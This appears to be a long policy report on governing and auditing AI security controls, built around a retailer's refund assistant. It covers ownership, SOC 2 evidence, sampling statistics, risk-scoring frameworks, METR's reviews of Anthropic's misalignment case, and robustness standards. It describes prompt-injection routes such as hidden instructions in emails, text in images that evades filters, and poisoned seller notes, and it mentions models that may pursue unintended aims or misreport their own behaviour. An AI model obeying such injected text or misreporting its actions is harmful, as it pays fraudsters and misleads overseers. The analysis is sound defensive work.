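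The retailer still needs a contract for the rows that involve the vendor. It can't appoint an executive at another company, but it can ask for a named contact, notice of model changes, and records showing which version of the model handled each email. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain an automated decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. The retailer would be in that position if a customer disputed a refusal and only the vendor knew which model had made it. New EU liability rules won't fill this gap soon. Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* the renewed calls for legislation after the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of suppliers.

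### Controls that nobody can fully own

Nobody can promise that the model will always distinguish instructions from data. The vendor can train it to do so, and the retailer can mark the emails, but Vassilev and colleagues found no complete defence. An executive accountable for "no successful prompt injections" will therefore eventually fail through no fault of their own. It is fairer and more useful to hold the vendor's executive accountable for things the vendor controls, such as testing every new version against adaptive attackers and disclosing the results.

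The vendor and the retailer also need each other to spot a wave of attacks. The vendor might notice the same hidden sentence in requests from six shops, but it can't tell which refunds were wrong. The retailer can see that 500 accounts were paid for similar complaints, but not that other shops had the same problem last week. Each can own its half of the monitoring, but someone also has to be responsible for calling the other company. The retailer's incident staff have more reason to do this, since their company is losing the money.

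Controls on text from outside sellers are even harder to assign. A seller writes a product note, the marketplace team publishes it, and the order lookup passes it to the assistant. The marketplace team may check notes for false claims about kettles without considering that a note could contain instructions to a machine. The assistant's manager knows about that danger but doesn't control what sellers write. In this case the manager could stop the lookup from returning the notes, so that one person can own the control instead of three parties having to share it.

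If no such replacement exists, the retailer should record the gap as a risk for the finance director to accept. Listing it under two companies' names in a RACI chart would make the gap look closed while it was still open.

### One accountable owner or several

The case for making one person accountable is that when two people share responsibility, each can assume the other has acted. A single owner can also look at the whole system, and attackers often get in where its parts meet. In Gray Swan's harder test of Fable 5.1, for example, someone who owned only that model could have reported a perfect result, because every breach came through the older model behind it. At the retailer, the filter, the model and the payment tool might each pass their own owner's tests while the assistant as a whole still pays a fraudster.

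Critics of single ownership reply that it can become a way of choosing in advance whom to blame. An owner who expects to lose their job over a successful attack has a reason to commission easy tests and keep quiet about near misses. A sole owner may also be away when an attack happens. Measure 8.1 avoids some of this by spreading ownership among several executives and their managers, though each of them can then more easily blame another.

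Very little evidence compares the two. Grant Thornton's account of blurred accountability is an impression from client work. American Banker cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but few companies used generative AI in 2021, and the finding doesn't show whether unclear ownership caused any of the lawsuits. A company could compare the two in its own past incidents by counting how often a control failed because nobody had acted, and how often the owner had acted but lacked the power to fix the problem.

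Making one person accountable for the whole assistant, with separate owners for its controls, still seems the better choice. The retailer's losses don't depend on which part failed, so somebody should be answerable for all of them. But that person needs the authority to take the assistant offline, and a different person should choose the testers.

### Security teams and product teams

The retailer must also decide whether its central security team or each product team should own these controls. Attack testing takes skills that few product teams have, and a central team that sees all 40 tools can recognise an attack it has already seen on another tool. Product teams, however, know their own systems better. The people who run the refund assistant know which complaints get a refund without further checks, which is where a fraudster would start. They can also change a prompt or remove a tool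 the same afternoon.

A central team can also become a bottleneck. Suppose 15 of the 40 tools use the vendor's model and each needs three days of new tests after an update. That makes 45 days of work, or three weeks for a team of three, during which the tools are offline or untested. If the vendor updates its model every couple of months, these retests alone will take about a third of the team's time.

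The bank guidance and Measure 8.1 both suggest a division that avoids the worst of these problems: the business owns the risk, and people who don't run the product challenge it. At the retailer, each product team would own its controls and rerun a standard set of known attacks as soon as the vendor announces an update. The security team would reserve its time for adaptive attacks on the few tools that strangers can reach and would want to exploit, and it would have the power to block a release. It should also own whatever all the tools share, such as an email filter, because no product team would take responsibility for a filter that 39 other tools depend on.

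A retailer with 30 employees has no security team to give this power to. It could hire an outside tester for a few days before each major release, provided the tester reports to someone other than the manager responsible for the assistant being tested.

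## What shows that a control works

The manager of the refund assistant will eventually have to convince an insurer, an auditor or the retailer's board that its controls work. Suppose the insurer asks about the input filter, a program that reads each email before the model does and holds back any that seem to contain hidden instructions. The answer "it works" could mean that the retailer has a filter, that it is well designed, that it screened the emails it was supposed to screen, or that fraudsters can't get past it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a company can easily offer evidence for one as if it proved another.

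### Four claims about the same filter

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | A policy that requires it, an entry in the control register, the software's settings | The filter may read only the subject line |
| It is well designed | A review by someone who didn't build it, covering how it would deal with the stated risk | An engineer may have switched it off since |
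| It was carried out | Logs of screened emails, and tickets recording what staff did with the blocked ones | The filter may have read a hostile email and let it through |
| It stops attacks | Attack tests by people who know how the filter works | The testers may have missed an attack that works |

A retailer could prove that its filter exists, is well designed and ran every day, and still pay out on the kettle complaint because the filter classified the hidden sentence as harmless. Attack tests are therefore needed too, but they don't replace the other evidence. If a tester fails to get past the filter, probably on a copy of the live system, that doesn't show the live filter was switched on a few days later.

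### SOC 2 reports

Accountants have well-developed methods for checking the design and operation of controls. A company that buys software often asks the vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls under rules from the American Institute of CPAs. The vendor describes its system and controls, and the accountant judges them against general criteria for security and, if the vendor chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

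A Type 1 report covers design effectiveness on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions, which are cases where the company didn't carry out the control as described. For a Type 1 report covering the retailer's filter on 30 June, the accountant might read the settings and follow one email through the system. That report would still be correct if an engineer turned the filter off on 1 July. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the accountant would pick emails from the whole period and check each for a filter decision.

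Accountants collect evidence by asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records and repeating the control. Repeating the control comes closest to an attack test, because the accountant could send an email through the filter. But the accountant would normally do this to confirm that the filter works as the retailer described, whereas a fraudster would look for an email that it misses.

The wording of the control therefore matters a lot. If the retailer writes "the filter screens all incoming email", a hostile email that the filter screened and let through is not an exception. If it writes "the filter blocks at least 95% of attacks in the current test set, and the security team retests it after every update", the accountant can check the test results and the dates. The second wording is much more useful to the insurer, but the retailer has a reason to choose the first, because it leaves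 fewer ways for an exception to end up in its report.

The retailer should read its vendor's SOC 2 report with the same care. These reports usually list controls that the vendor assumes its customers have, such as limits on who can use an account. A retailer that reads only the accountant's opinion could miss the controls it has to run itself.

### What 25 clean cases prove

The filter handles 1,000 emails a day, or about 180,000 in six months. An auditor might pick 25 at random and find a logged filter decision for each one.

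If the true exception rate is *p*, the chance that 25 random cases contain no exception is (1 − *p*)²⁵, by the same arithmetic as for an attacker's repeated attempts. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the filter skipped no more than about 11% of the emails, but that could still be some 20,000 emails. One exception among the 25 would raise the bound to almost 18%. Sixty cases with no exceptions would lower it to about 5%, and the auditor would need 299 to lower it to 1%.

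Controls that people carry out infrequently are harder to sample. The finance team checks refunds every Friday, or 26 times in six months, and an auditor might look at five of those checks. If the team had skipped ten Fridays, a random sample of five would miss all ten about one time in 15. So an auditor who finds no skipped checks in the sample can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the team skipped ten.

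Auditors know that small samples are weak evidence and seldom rely on them alone. For an automated control, they often test one case of each kind and then check that nobody changed the software during the period. This is sound for the €200 ceiling, because code that rejects a €201 payment today will reject it tomorrow. It is much less sound for a filter built on a language model, which can block one hidden instruction and pass another with the same meaning. The retailer could also avoid sampling by having a program match all 180,000 emails to the filter's log, which would show almost exactly how many emails the filter skipped.

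### When the attacker picks the case

Even a perfect count of skipped emails is a poor guide to how the filter will perform against attackers. Suppose the filter can't read text inside pictures, and one email in 5,000 contains a picture with text, or 36 emails in six months. A random sample of 25 has about a 0.5% chance of including one. A program that checked every email would report that the filter had failed to screen 0.02% of them, which most auditors would consider excellent. A fraudster who discovers the gap will put the text of every email in a picture, and the filter will fail to screen 100% of those emails. A larger sample would only improve the estimate of the average failure rate for ordinary customers' emails.

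Auditors can get closer to the fraudster's view by deliberately choosing cases such as the largest refunds, emails with unusual attachments, and payments to several accounts at one address. They can't calculate an overall exception rate from cases chosen this way, but they are far more likely to notice the pictures. They can still only examine emails that have already been sent, whereas an attack tester can write new ones.

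### An evidence file for the input filter

The retailer could keep the following records about its filter. Each item goes out of date when the event in the last column happens, even if the document looks recent.

| Item | What it supports | What makes it stale |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the risk and threat model | Design | The assistant gets a new tool, a higher refund limit or a new source of text, such as sellers' notes |
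| Name of the owner, with their signed approval | Existence | The owner changes jobs, or someone alters the filter without asking them |
| Settings and version, including which parts of an email the filter reads | Existence and design | Any change to the settings, or an update from the filter's supplier |
| Design review, including what happens to an email if the filter crashes | Design | A change to the email software, the filter or the assistant's model |
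| Daily count of emails received and emails screened | Operation | The end of the period it covers |
| Tickets for blocked emails, with staff decisions and times | Operation | The end of the period, or a change in who handles them |
| Share of honest emails that the filter blocks | Design | A new kind of complaint, such as those about Christmas deliveries |
| Attack-test report, with the testers' knowledge, attempts and successes | Resistance to attack | A change to the filter, model, system prompt or tools, or a better method of attack |

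The share of honest emails blocked belongs in the file because staff may quietly loosen a filter that annoys customers. The daily count takes almost no effort and would reveal a filter that had stopped running. Such gaps can last for months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that goes through the AI company's own report for security readers, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier.

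If each item records the versions it applies to, software can spot most of the stale ones by comparing those versions with the ones now running. The attack-test report is the exception, because it can go out of date even when nothing at the retailer changes. Sonnet 5, for example, looked far weaker after Gray Swan improved its attack software. The retailer should therefore also give the report an expiry date, perhaps three months for a system that pays strangers.

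### Executable rules built from MITRE ATLAS

Two readers may judge a file like this differently. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to turn the judgment into a calculation that anyone can repeat. An assessor inspects specified files and scores each of 62 controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). An input filter scores 1 if it uses manual rules and 3 if it is "continuous & verified". Software then combines the scores using rules derived from MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques and their mitigations.

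Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation, while others can stand in for one another. The strength of the mitigation is the lower of two numbers: the lowest score among the mandatory controls and the highest score among the alternatives. For each attack technique, some mitigations are core and others optional. The software rates how feasible the technique is by taking the highest level that applies:

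- **Level 3:** at least one core mitigation has strength 0.
- **Level 2:** a core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0.
- **Level 1:** a core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1.
- **Level 0:** every core mitigation has strength 3 and every optional one at least 2.

Suppose the retailer treats the input filter (scored 2) and the limits on the assistant's tools (3) as mandatory against prompt injection, with monitoring (1) and sender blocking (3) as alternatives. The mitigation's strength is then 2. If this is the only core mitigation and the optional ones are strong, prompt injection gets level 1. If an engineer removes the filter, the level rises to 3, and anyone can trace the change to the missing file.

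Huang and colleagues ran 302 queries to check the rules with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical statements. It found no combination of scores that produced an undefined result, and none in which a stronger control made an attack look more feasible. This proves that the rules are consistent, but not that the levels match what attackers can do.

Huang and colleagues applied the framework to five open-source AI projects, using 54 attack techniques and the 15 controls that can be assessed from a public code repository. Raising eight controls to the top score on paper lowered a combined risk index by 7% to 18%. At least 19 techniques stayed at level 3 in every project because core controls were still missing. In a more realistic test, they added an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic code scan to copies of two projects. This lowered one technique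 in each project by one level. The framework therefore responds to real changes, but only slightly to small ones.

The calculation is repeatable, but the scores that go into it are less so. Two assessors who scored the same 15 controls in two projects agreed exactly on 60% of them and were within one level on all but one, a vulnerability scan that one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. The choice of rules also affects the result. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible result, and the eight improvements made no difference.

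Huang and colleagues wanted to replace narrative statements with engineering evidence, but only partly succeeded. For 12 of the 15 controls, the files an assessor may use include written documents, such as a project's README (its introductory text) or its security policy. An incident-response plan can therefore earn points just for being described in a document. To limit generous scoring, they treat missing evidence as a missing control and keep the lower score when the evidence stays ambiguous.

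They also ran no attacks. Their scoring guide gives full marks for routine automated jailbreak testing, whatever the tests find. The retailer's filter could score 3 and lower prompt injection to level 0 even if it was one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues beat more than 90% of the time. The framework is good for noticing when a control has disappeared between two releases, but its levels don't measure resistance to attack.

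### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes attaching the rules to the agent itself. A Policy Card is a structured file that lists what an agent may do, must refuse and must pass to a person. It also specifies the records to keep, the limits that trigger a review, who approved any exception and when it expires. Each card has a version number and references to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act.

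The main example is a bank's payments agent, which may pay up to £2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device seems trustworthy, the payee is not under sanctions and the customer has paid that payee before. If a first payment is £1,000 or more, the agent must refer it to a person. It must refuse to pay if the identity check failed. The bank keeps the logs for 90 days and reviews them every 14 days. A card for the refund assistant could state the €200 ceiling and require each payment record to include the order number, the filter's decision and the model version. An auditor could then search for refunds whose records lack any of these entries.

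A validator checks each card before use and rejects any with missing sections, an end date before its start date, or logs that the company would delete before the next review. Mavračić reports that example cards for banking, medical triage and military planning passed.

Passing the validator means that the file is in order, but its rules may still have gaps or conflicts. A first payment of £500 to a new payee, with everything else normal, matches none of the three payment rules that Mavračić prints. A low-risk payment with a mismatched location matches both the rule that allows it and the one that requires a person. The printed rules are a selection, so the full card may settle both cases, but the validator's listed checks don't include a search for such problems. The solver that Huang and colleagues used could run that search.

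The bank aims to keep payments that break the rules to at most 1% over 30 days. At 10,000 attempted payments a month, it could meet that target even if one fraudster committed 100 violations. Mavračić sets stricter limits for the worst cases, so a single transfer to someone under sanctions triggers an immediate review. The log also covers only 90 days, so an auditor writing a six-month Type 2 report in July could no longer inspect the records from January.

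Enforcement matters more than any of these details. Mavračić describes software gateways that check each action against the card, but also agents that read their own cards, enforce them and record evidence. An agent that a hidden instruction has fooled is an unreliable source of evidence about its own behaviour. The retailer's payment software should therefore enforce the rules and write the log. Mavračić suggests stress tests with simulated fraud but reports no results from them or from any live agent, so nobody yet knows how well the cards work under attack.

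### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A conclusion can also be right when the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several ways the company's models might cause a catastrophe, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment across the board is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

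Three members of the evaluation organisation METR reviewed this case in October. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards or the training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

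The retailer could be in the same position after a year without a wrongful refund. The risk may have been low because no capable fraudster had tried, and the quiet year would then be no evidence that the filter works. The reason for the low risk can also disappear, for example if Anthropic's next model is more capable or if someone posts a working email on a fraud forum.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which is the same mistake as counting an email with no log entry as screened. METR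 would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

These reviews also have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November work. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.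 METR helpfully listed what it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust its judgment of the hidden evidence.

Some critics don't think METR has earned that trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, since a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have called the company's evidence inadequate.

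In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic worry that the science of auditing is less developed than talk of auditing suggests. AI companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The refund assistant is an easier case because an unearned refund is a clear failure. The retailer can therefore write a claim about its filter that an outsider could prove false.

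### Whether compulsory audits have substance

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", criticising the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that in a review of 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city's agency had found one.

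The agency had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues described the underlying problem in a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*. They had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. The retailer has similar discretion in choosing the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

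These findings concern whether audits exist and whether anyone checks, but they reveal little about the quality of the audits that employers did commission. Better evidence on quality comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some plants instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to repeat measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

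A retailer that picks and pays its own attack testers gives them the same incentive that auditors had under the old system in Gujarat. The insurer could remove much of that incentive by choosing the testers itself and occasionally having a second team repeat part of their work. Attacking a language model is more complicated than measuring smoke, so the change might have a smaller effect than it did in Gujarat, but it would cost little to try.

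Auditors can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that they promise only reasonable assurance about stated criteria, and that customers misread a clean report if they take it as proof that fraud can't happen. Audit methods are also good at finding neglect, such as a refund ceiling that nobody lowered after Christmas. And an audit office discovered how many problems New York's agency had missed.

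Auditors test the claims management gives them. If a retailer claims only that its filter runs, auditors will check that it runs. If it claims that outside testers made 3,000 attempts against the current version and got no unearned refunds, auditors can check who the testers were, which version they attacked and whether the payment records match the claim. They would still need specialists to judge whether the attacks were any good.

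## Whether a standard can set a pass mark for adversarial robustness

Specialists can judge whether the attacks on the refund assistant were any good, but they can't tell the retailer what result to require. If 3,000 attempts produce one unearned refund, the product owner may call that a pass and the insurer a failure. A technical standard could settle the question, as standards already do for how much weight a ladder must hold. Committees have worked on standards for AI robustness for years, but have found it much easier to agree on methods and documents than on what results to require.

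### Five parts of a usable requirement

A tester can't use a rule that the assistant "shall resist prompt injection", because almost every system resists some attacks and fails against others. A testable rule needs five parts. The figures in the table are only examples.

| Part | Example for the refund assistant | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to preserve | It pays no refund that the policy forbids, and still pays at least 98% of valid claims | An assistant that refuses everybody passes |
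| Attacks | Instructions hidden in emails, attachments and sellers' notes, rewritten after each failure | Testers send only well-known attacks |
| Attacker's knowledge and budget | Three experienced testers who know the system prompt and the defences, with ten accounts and ten days | The company hires a beginner for an afternoon |
| Measure | The share of attempts that lead to a forbidden payment | The company counts by attempt or by scenario, whichever looks better |
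| Acceptance criterion | 95% confidence that this share is below 0.1% | The report gives a rate, but nobody knows whether it is good enough |

Small changes to the acceptance criterion can reverse the result. One forbidden payment in 3,000 attempts is a rate of 0.033%, well below 0.1%. But the 95% upper bound, calculated as for an auditor's sample, is about 0.16%, so the assistant fails the criterion in the table. To pass, it would need about 4,740 attempts with only that one failure. If the criterion were "no successful attacks", the assistant would fail however many more attempts the testers made. The company would then have a reason to end testing after 50 attempts, before an attack succeeded.

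These bounds also treat the attempts as independent, which hostile emails rarely are. Testers could send 3,000 copies of one email with different greetings and technically meet the requirement. A standard would therefore have to specify how varied the attempts must be, which is hard to express as a number.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 fixes

ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Part 1 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes Part 1 as the only international robustness standard that the EU had adopted by then, and finds it "highly generic". Part 1 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, a definition that no system meets if it is taken literally.

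Part 1 sorts the methods of assessment into three groups:

- **Statistical methods** compare performance on an ordinary reference set with performance on altered inputs. If the retailer's fraud filter is right about 95% of ordinary emails and 88% of emails with typing errors, its performance drops by seven percentage points. The filter counts as robust if the drop stays within a chosen limit.
- **Formal methods** prove mathematically that a property holds, but only under restrictive assumptions.
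- **Empirical methods** rely on experiments, observation and expert judgment. Attack tests by people fit best here.

Part 1 also lists performance measures, such as accuracy and recall (the share of real cases that a system finds), but it doesn't specify which alterations to test or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. The retailer could test its filter only on typing errors, which no fraudster relies on, allow a ten-point drop, and truthfully report that it had used a method from ISO/IEC 24029.

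Part 2, from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. One such method calculates every score a model could produce when its inputs vary within set limits. For example, a tiny classifier might look at two pixels of a photograph, with brightness *x*₁ and *x*₂, and report a damaged kettle if 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is above zero. A photograph with *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.3 scores 0.7. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, which proves that no permitted change can turn "damaged" into "intact". If the limit is 0.3, the lowest score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the proof fails.

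Software can calculate such ranges for a network with many layers, but they are usually wider than the true ones, so a failed proof doesn't show that an attack exists. Part 2 helps an engineer do this work properly, but the engineer still chooses between 0.1 and 0.3, and in this example the result depends on that choice.

Part 3 was still in preparation in November 2025, and European bodies had not adopted Part 2, according to Tamponi and colleagues. They expected Part 3 to cover methods for assessing adversarial robustness and robustness to changes in the data, which would make it the most useful part for an attack tester. They doubted that one more document could give enough detail for every use. The series also covers only neural networks, so it applies to the vendor's language model but not to the payment software that checks each order, which may stop more fraud than the model does.

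### What the European draft prEN 18282 contains

CEN's draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, could have more legal force. It is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the duty to resist attacks. It applies to high-risk systems such as the retailer's hiring assistant, but companies can also use it for others, including the refund assistant. The free sample of the May 2026 draft contains the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions. The requirements are in the full document, which DIN, the German standards body, sells in CEN's English version from €149.80. The contents list shows the requirements' headings and page numbers.

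The draft's scope offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. These resemble a pass mark, but the introduction qualifies them. It says that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so the draft doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. It also lets a provider use an alternative where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies the alternative in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but it means that two providers could follow the same standard with quite different defences.

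The definitions fill a gap in the law by naming prompt injection, which Article 15(5) does not mention. They separate direct from indirect injection much as Vassilev and colleagues do. A seller's product note with hidden instructions could arguably count as data poisoning as well as indirect injection, because the draft's definition of poisoning covers data that a system retrieves while running. The draft deals with poisoning and generative AI in separate clauses, so a provider might be able to choose the clause with the easier tests.

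Clause 10 covers measures against attacks. According to the contents list, it has sections on data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, each with subheadings for the five verbs in Article 15(5), from "prevent" to "control". A sixth section, on threats to generative AI, including large language models, has no subheadings and takes up about a page at most, whereas the one on adversarial attacks takes up more than two. If all the rules on prompt injection are in that section, the draft gives the least space to the attack that most threatens the hiring assistant.

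Clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing, with headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. So at least two of the five parts of a usable requirement have their own heading. The attacker's budget and the measure do not, though the text on test design may cover them. Other headings in clause 11 cover red-team testing and the points in a system's life that trigger a test.

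The acceptance criteria are in clause 11.9, which shares a page with four other headings, leaving too little space for a table of pass marks for different attacks and uses. The clause more likely requires providers to set and justify their own criteria, as the related draft on risk management does for acceptable risk. This is an inference from the layout, and the clause could still contain one short rule for all providers.

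Documentation gets more space, with headings in Clause 12 for the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing, and instructions for use. An authority investigating the hiring assistant could then at least check what kind of attacker the retailer had assumed, even if the standard had left that choice to the retailer.

### The draft after its public enquiry

On 7 May 2026, CEN submitted the draft to an enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The German comment period ended on 15 July, but no result of the enquiry seems to be public. CEN's catalogue still shows the draft at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists it as under development. The January date is plausible because EN 18286, a standard on quality management, took about nine months from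 enquiry draft to publication.

People who objected to the acceptance criteria in the enquiry may have to wait much longer for a change. In October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described a temporary procedure to speed up their AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive and they skip the usual formal vote, they deal with the comments in the next version, which they start right after publishing the first. The first edition could therefore have a weak pass mark, or none, even if many commenters objected.

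A published standard gives providers a presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that makes harmonised standards attractive, only after the European Commission has reviewed and accepted it. In its February 2026 reply to questions from the European Ombudsman, the Commission reports that it found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management duty, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's. A February 2025 review of all the draft AI standards had also found problems with the level of detail in their technical requirements.

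The Commission uses a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. If clause 11.9 simply lets providers choose a threshold, it might not meet the first criterion.

Reproducibility may cause more trouble. Any laboratory can send the same 500 hostile CVs to a hiring assistant and compare the results. But a skilled attacker adapts each attempt to how the earlier ones failed, so two teams won't run the same test. If applied strictly, the checklist would favour fixed sets of attacks, which are the tests that weak defences pass most easily. Under another criterion, requirements should concern the product, not the provider's competence or resources. This could rule out requiring providers to employ good testers, but probably not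 requiring the product to withstand a defined attacker.

### How ETSI EN 304 223 compares

ETSI, Europe's standards body for telecommunications, has already finished a standard on AI security, EN 304 223. It is based on a British government code of practice, and its 13 principles set baseline requirements from a system's design to the end of its life. The standard assigns duties to parties including developers and system operators. In the running example, the vendor would have to test its model before release, and the retailer would have to test the assistant before deployment. The standard also recommends using independent testers with relevant skills.

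This division of work suits the refund assistant better than a standard written mainly for providers of high-risk systems, and ETSI's standards are free to download. But EN 304 223 doesn't state how many attacks the testers should try or what result the system must reach. A retailer could follow the standard by testing with 50 weak emails, as it could under EC-Council's framework. EN 304 223 also carries no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, for which the Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC.

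### Why the right test depends on the system

Tamponi and colleagues think a single general test for robustness is the wrong goal. When someone claims a system is robust, they ask which aspect of its performance has to stay stable and which changes it must withstand.

The errors a system can tolerate depend on which mistakes do the most harm. A video filter for children should almost never show something harmful, even if it hides some acceptable videos. A shop that wants to catch nearly every shoplifter may tolerate false alarms. The importance of resisting deliberate attacks also depends on the use. Such attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread.

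They trace these differences to the use, the data and the model. Images and text need different tests because blur or bad weather can degrade an image, while a text can change by a letter, a word or a whole sentence. Some technical choices also involve trade-offs. For example, batch normalisation, a common training technique, can make a model more accurate but has made some models easier to attack.

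Their main example is a pair of studies in which researchers used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images but tested robustness in very different ways.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Expected problem | Deliberate manipulation | Patients unlike those in the training data |
| Test | Six attack methods, each at three strengths | Training on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, testing on American ones |
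| Measure | AUROC before and after the attacks, and attack success rate | AUROC before and after the change of population |

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The kidney researchers also tried two kinds of defensive training and measured how often attacks caused a wrong answer on 450 selected image tiles.

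The comparison shows that researchers test similar systems differently, but it is weaker evidence that they should. The kidney researchers trained their model on one collection of images and tested it on another, from Aachen, so their test also involved a change of data. Somebody who needs a clear chest X-ray for a visa has a reason to tamper with one. A standard could reasonably require both kinds of test for both systems. The comparison also gives no pass mark for either model.

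Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set common principles, terms and minimum evidence. Standards for particular fields, such as healthcare, would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible remedies at each stage of a system's life. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and experiences. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision.

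The proposal follows the Commission's request to the standards bodies, which asks for at least a range of technical options and allows for specifications by sector. A standard for agents that make payments, with a list of attacks that covered sellers' notes as well as emails, would help the retailer. But most of the general standards, which were due in April 2025, are still unfinished, and each field would need another committee. Providers would also have a reason to recommend tests that their own products pass. And because providers' contributions would be informative only, testing against a new attack from the repository would give a company no presumption of conformity.

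### The case for one threshold for everybody

Suppose two vendors sell hiring assistants. One paid for an afternoon of testing and reports that 2% of attacks succeeded, while the other paid for ten days and reports 5%. An employer can't tell which product is safer, and the vendor that tested more carefully looks worse. With a common test and a common threshold, careful testing would no longer put a vendor at a disadvantage.

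A pass mark would also make the law easier to enforce. An authority that accuses a provider of missing an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity has to argue about what is appropriate, but with a pass mark it could point to a failed test. The presumption of conformity makes a pass mark more important. If a harmonised standard let providers set their own threshold, a provider could choose 5%, justify it in writing and claim the presumption. The authority would then have to prove that 5% was too high, and the provider might be better protected than if there were no standard.

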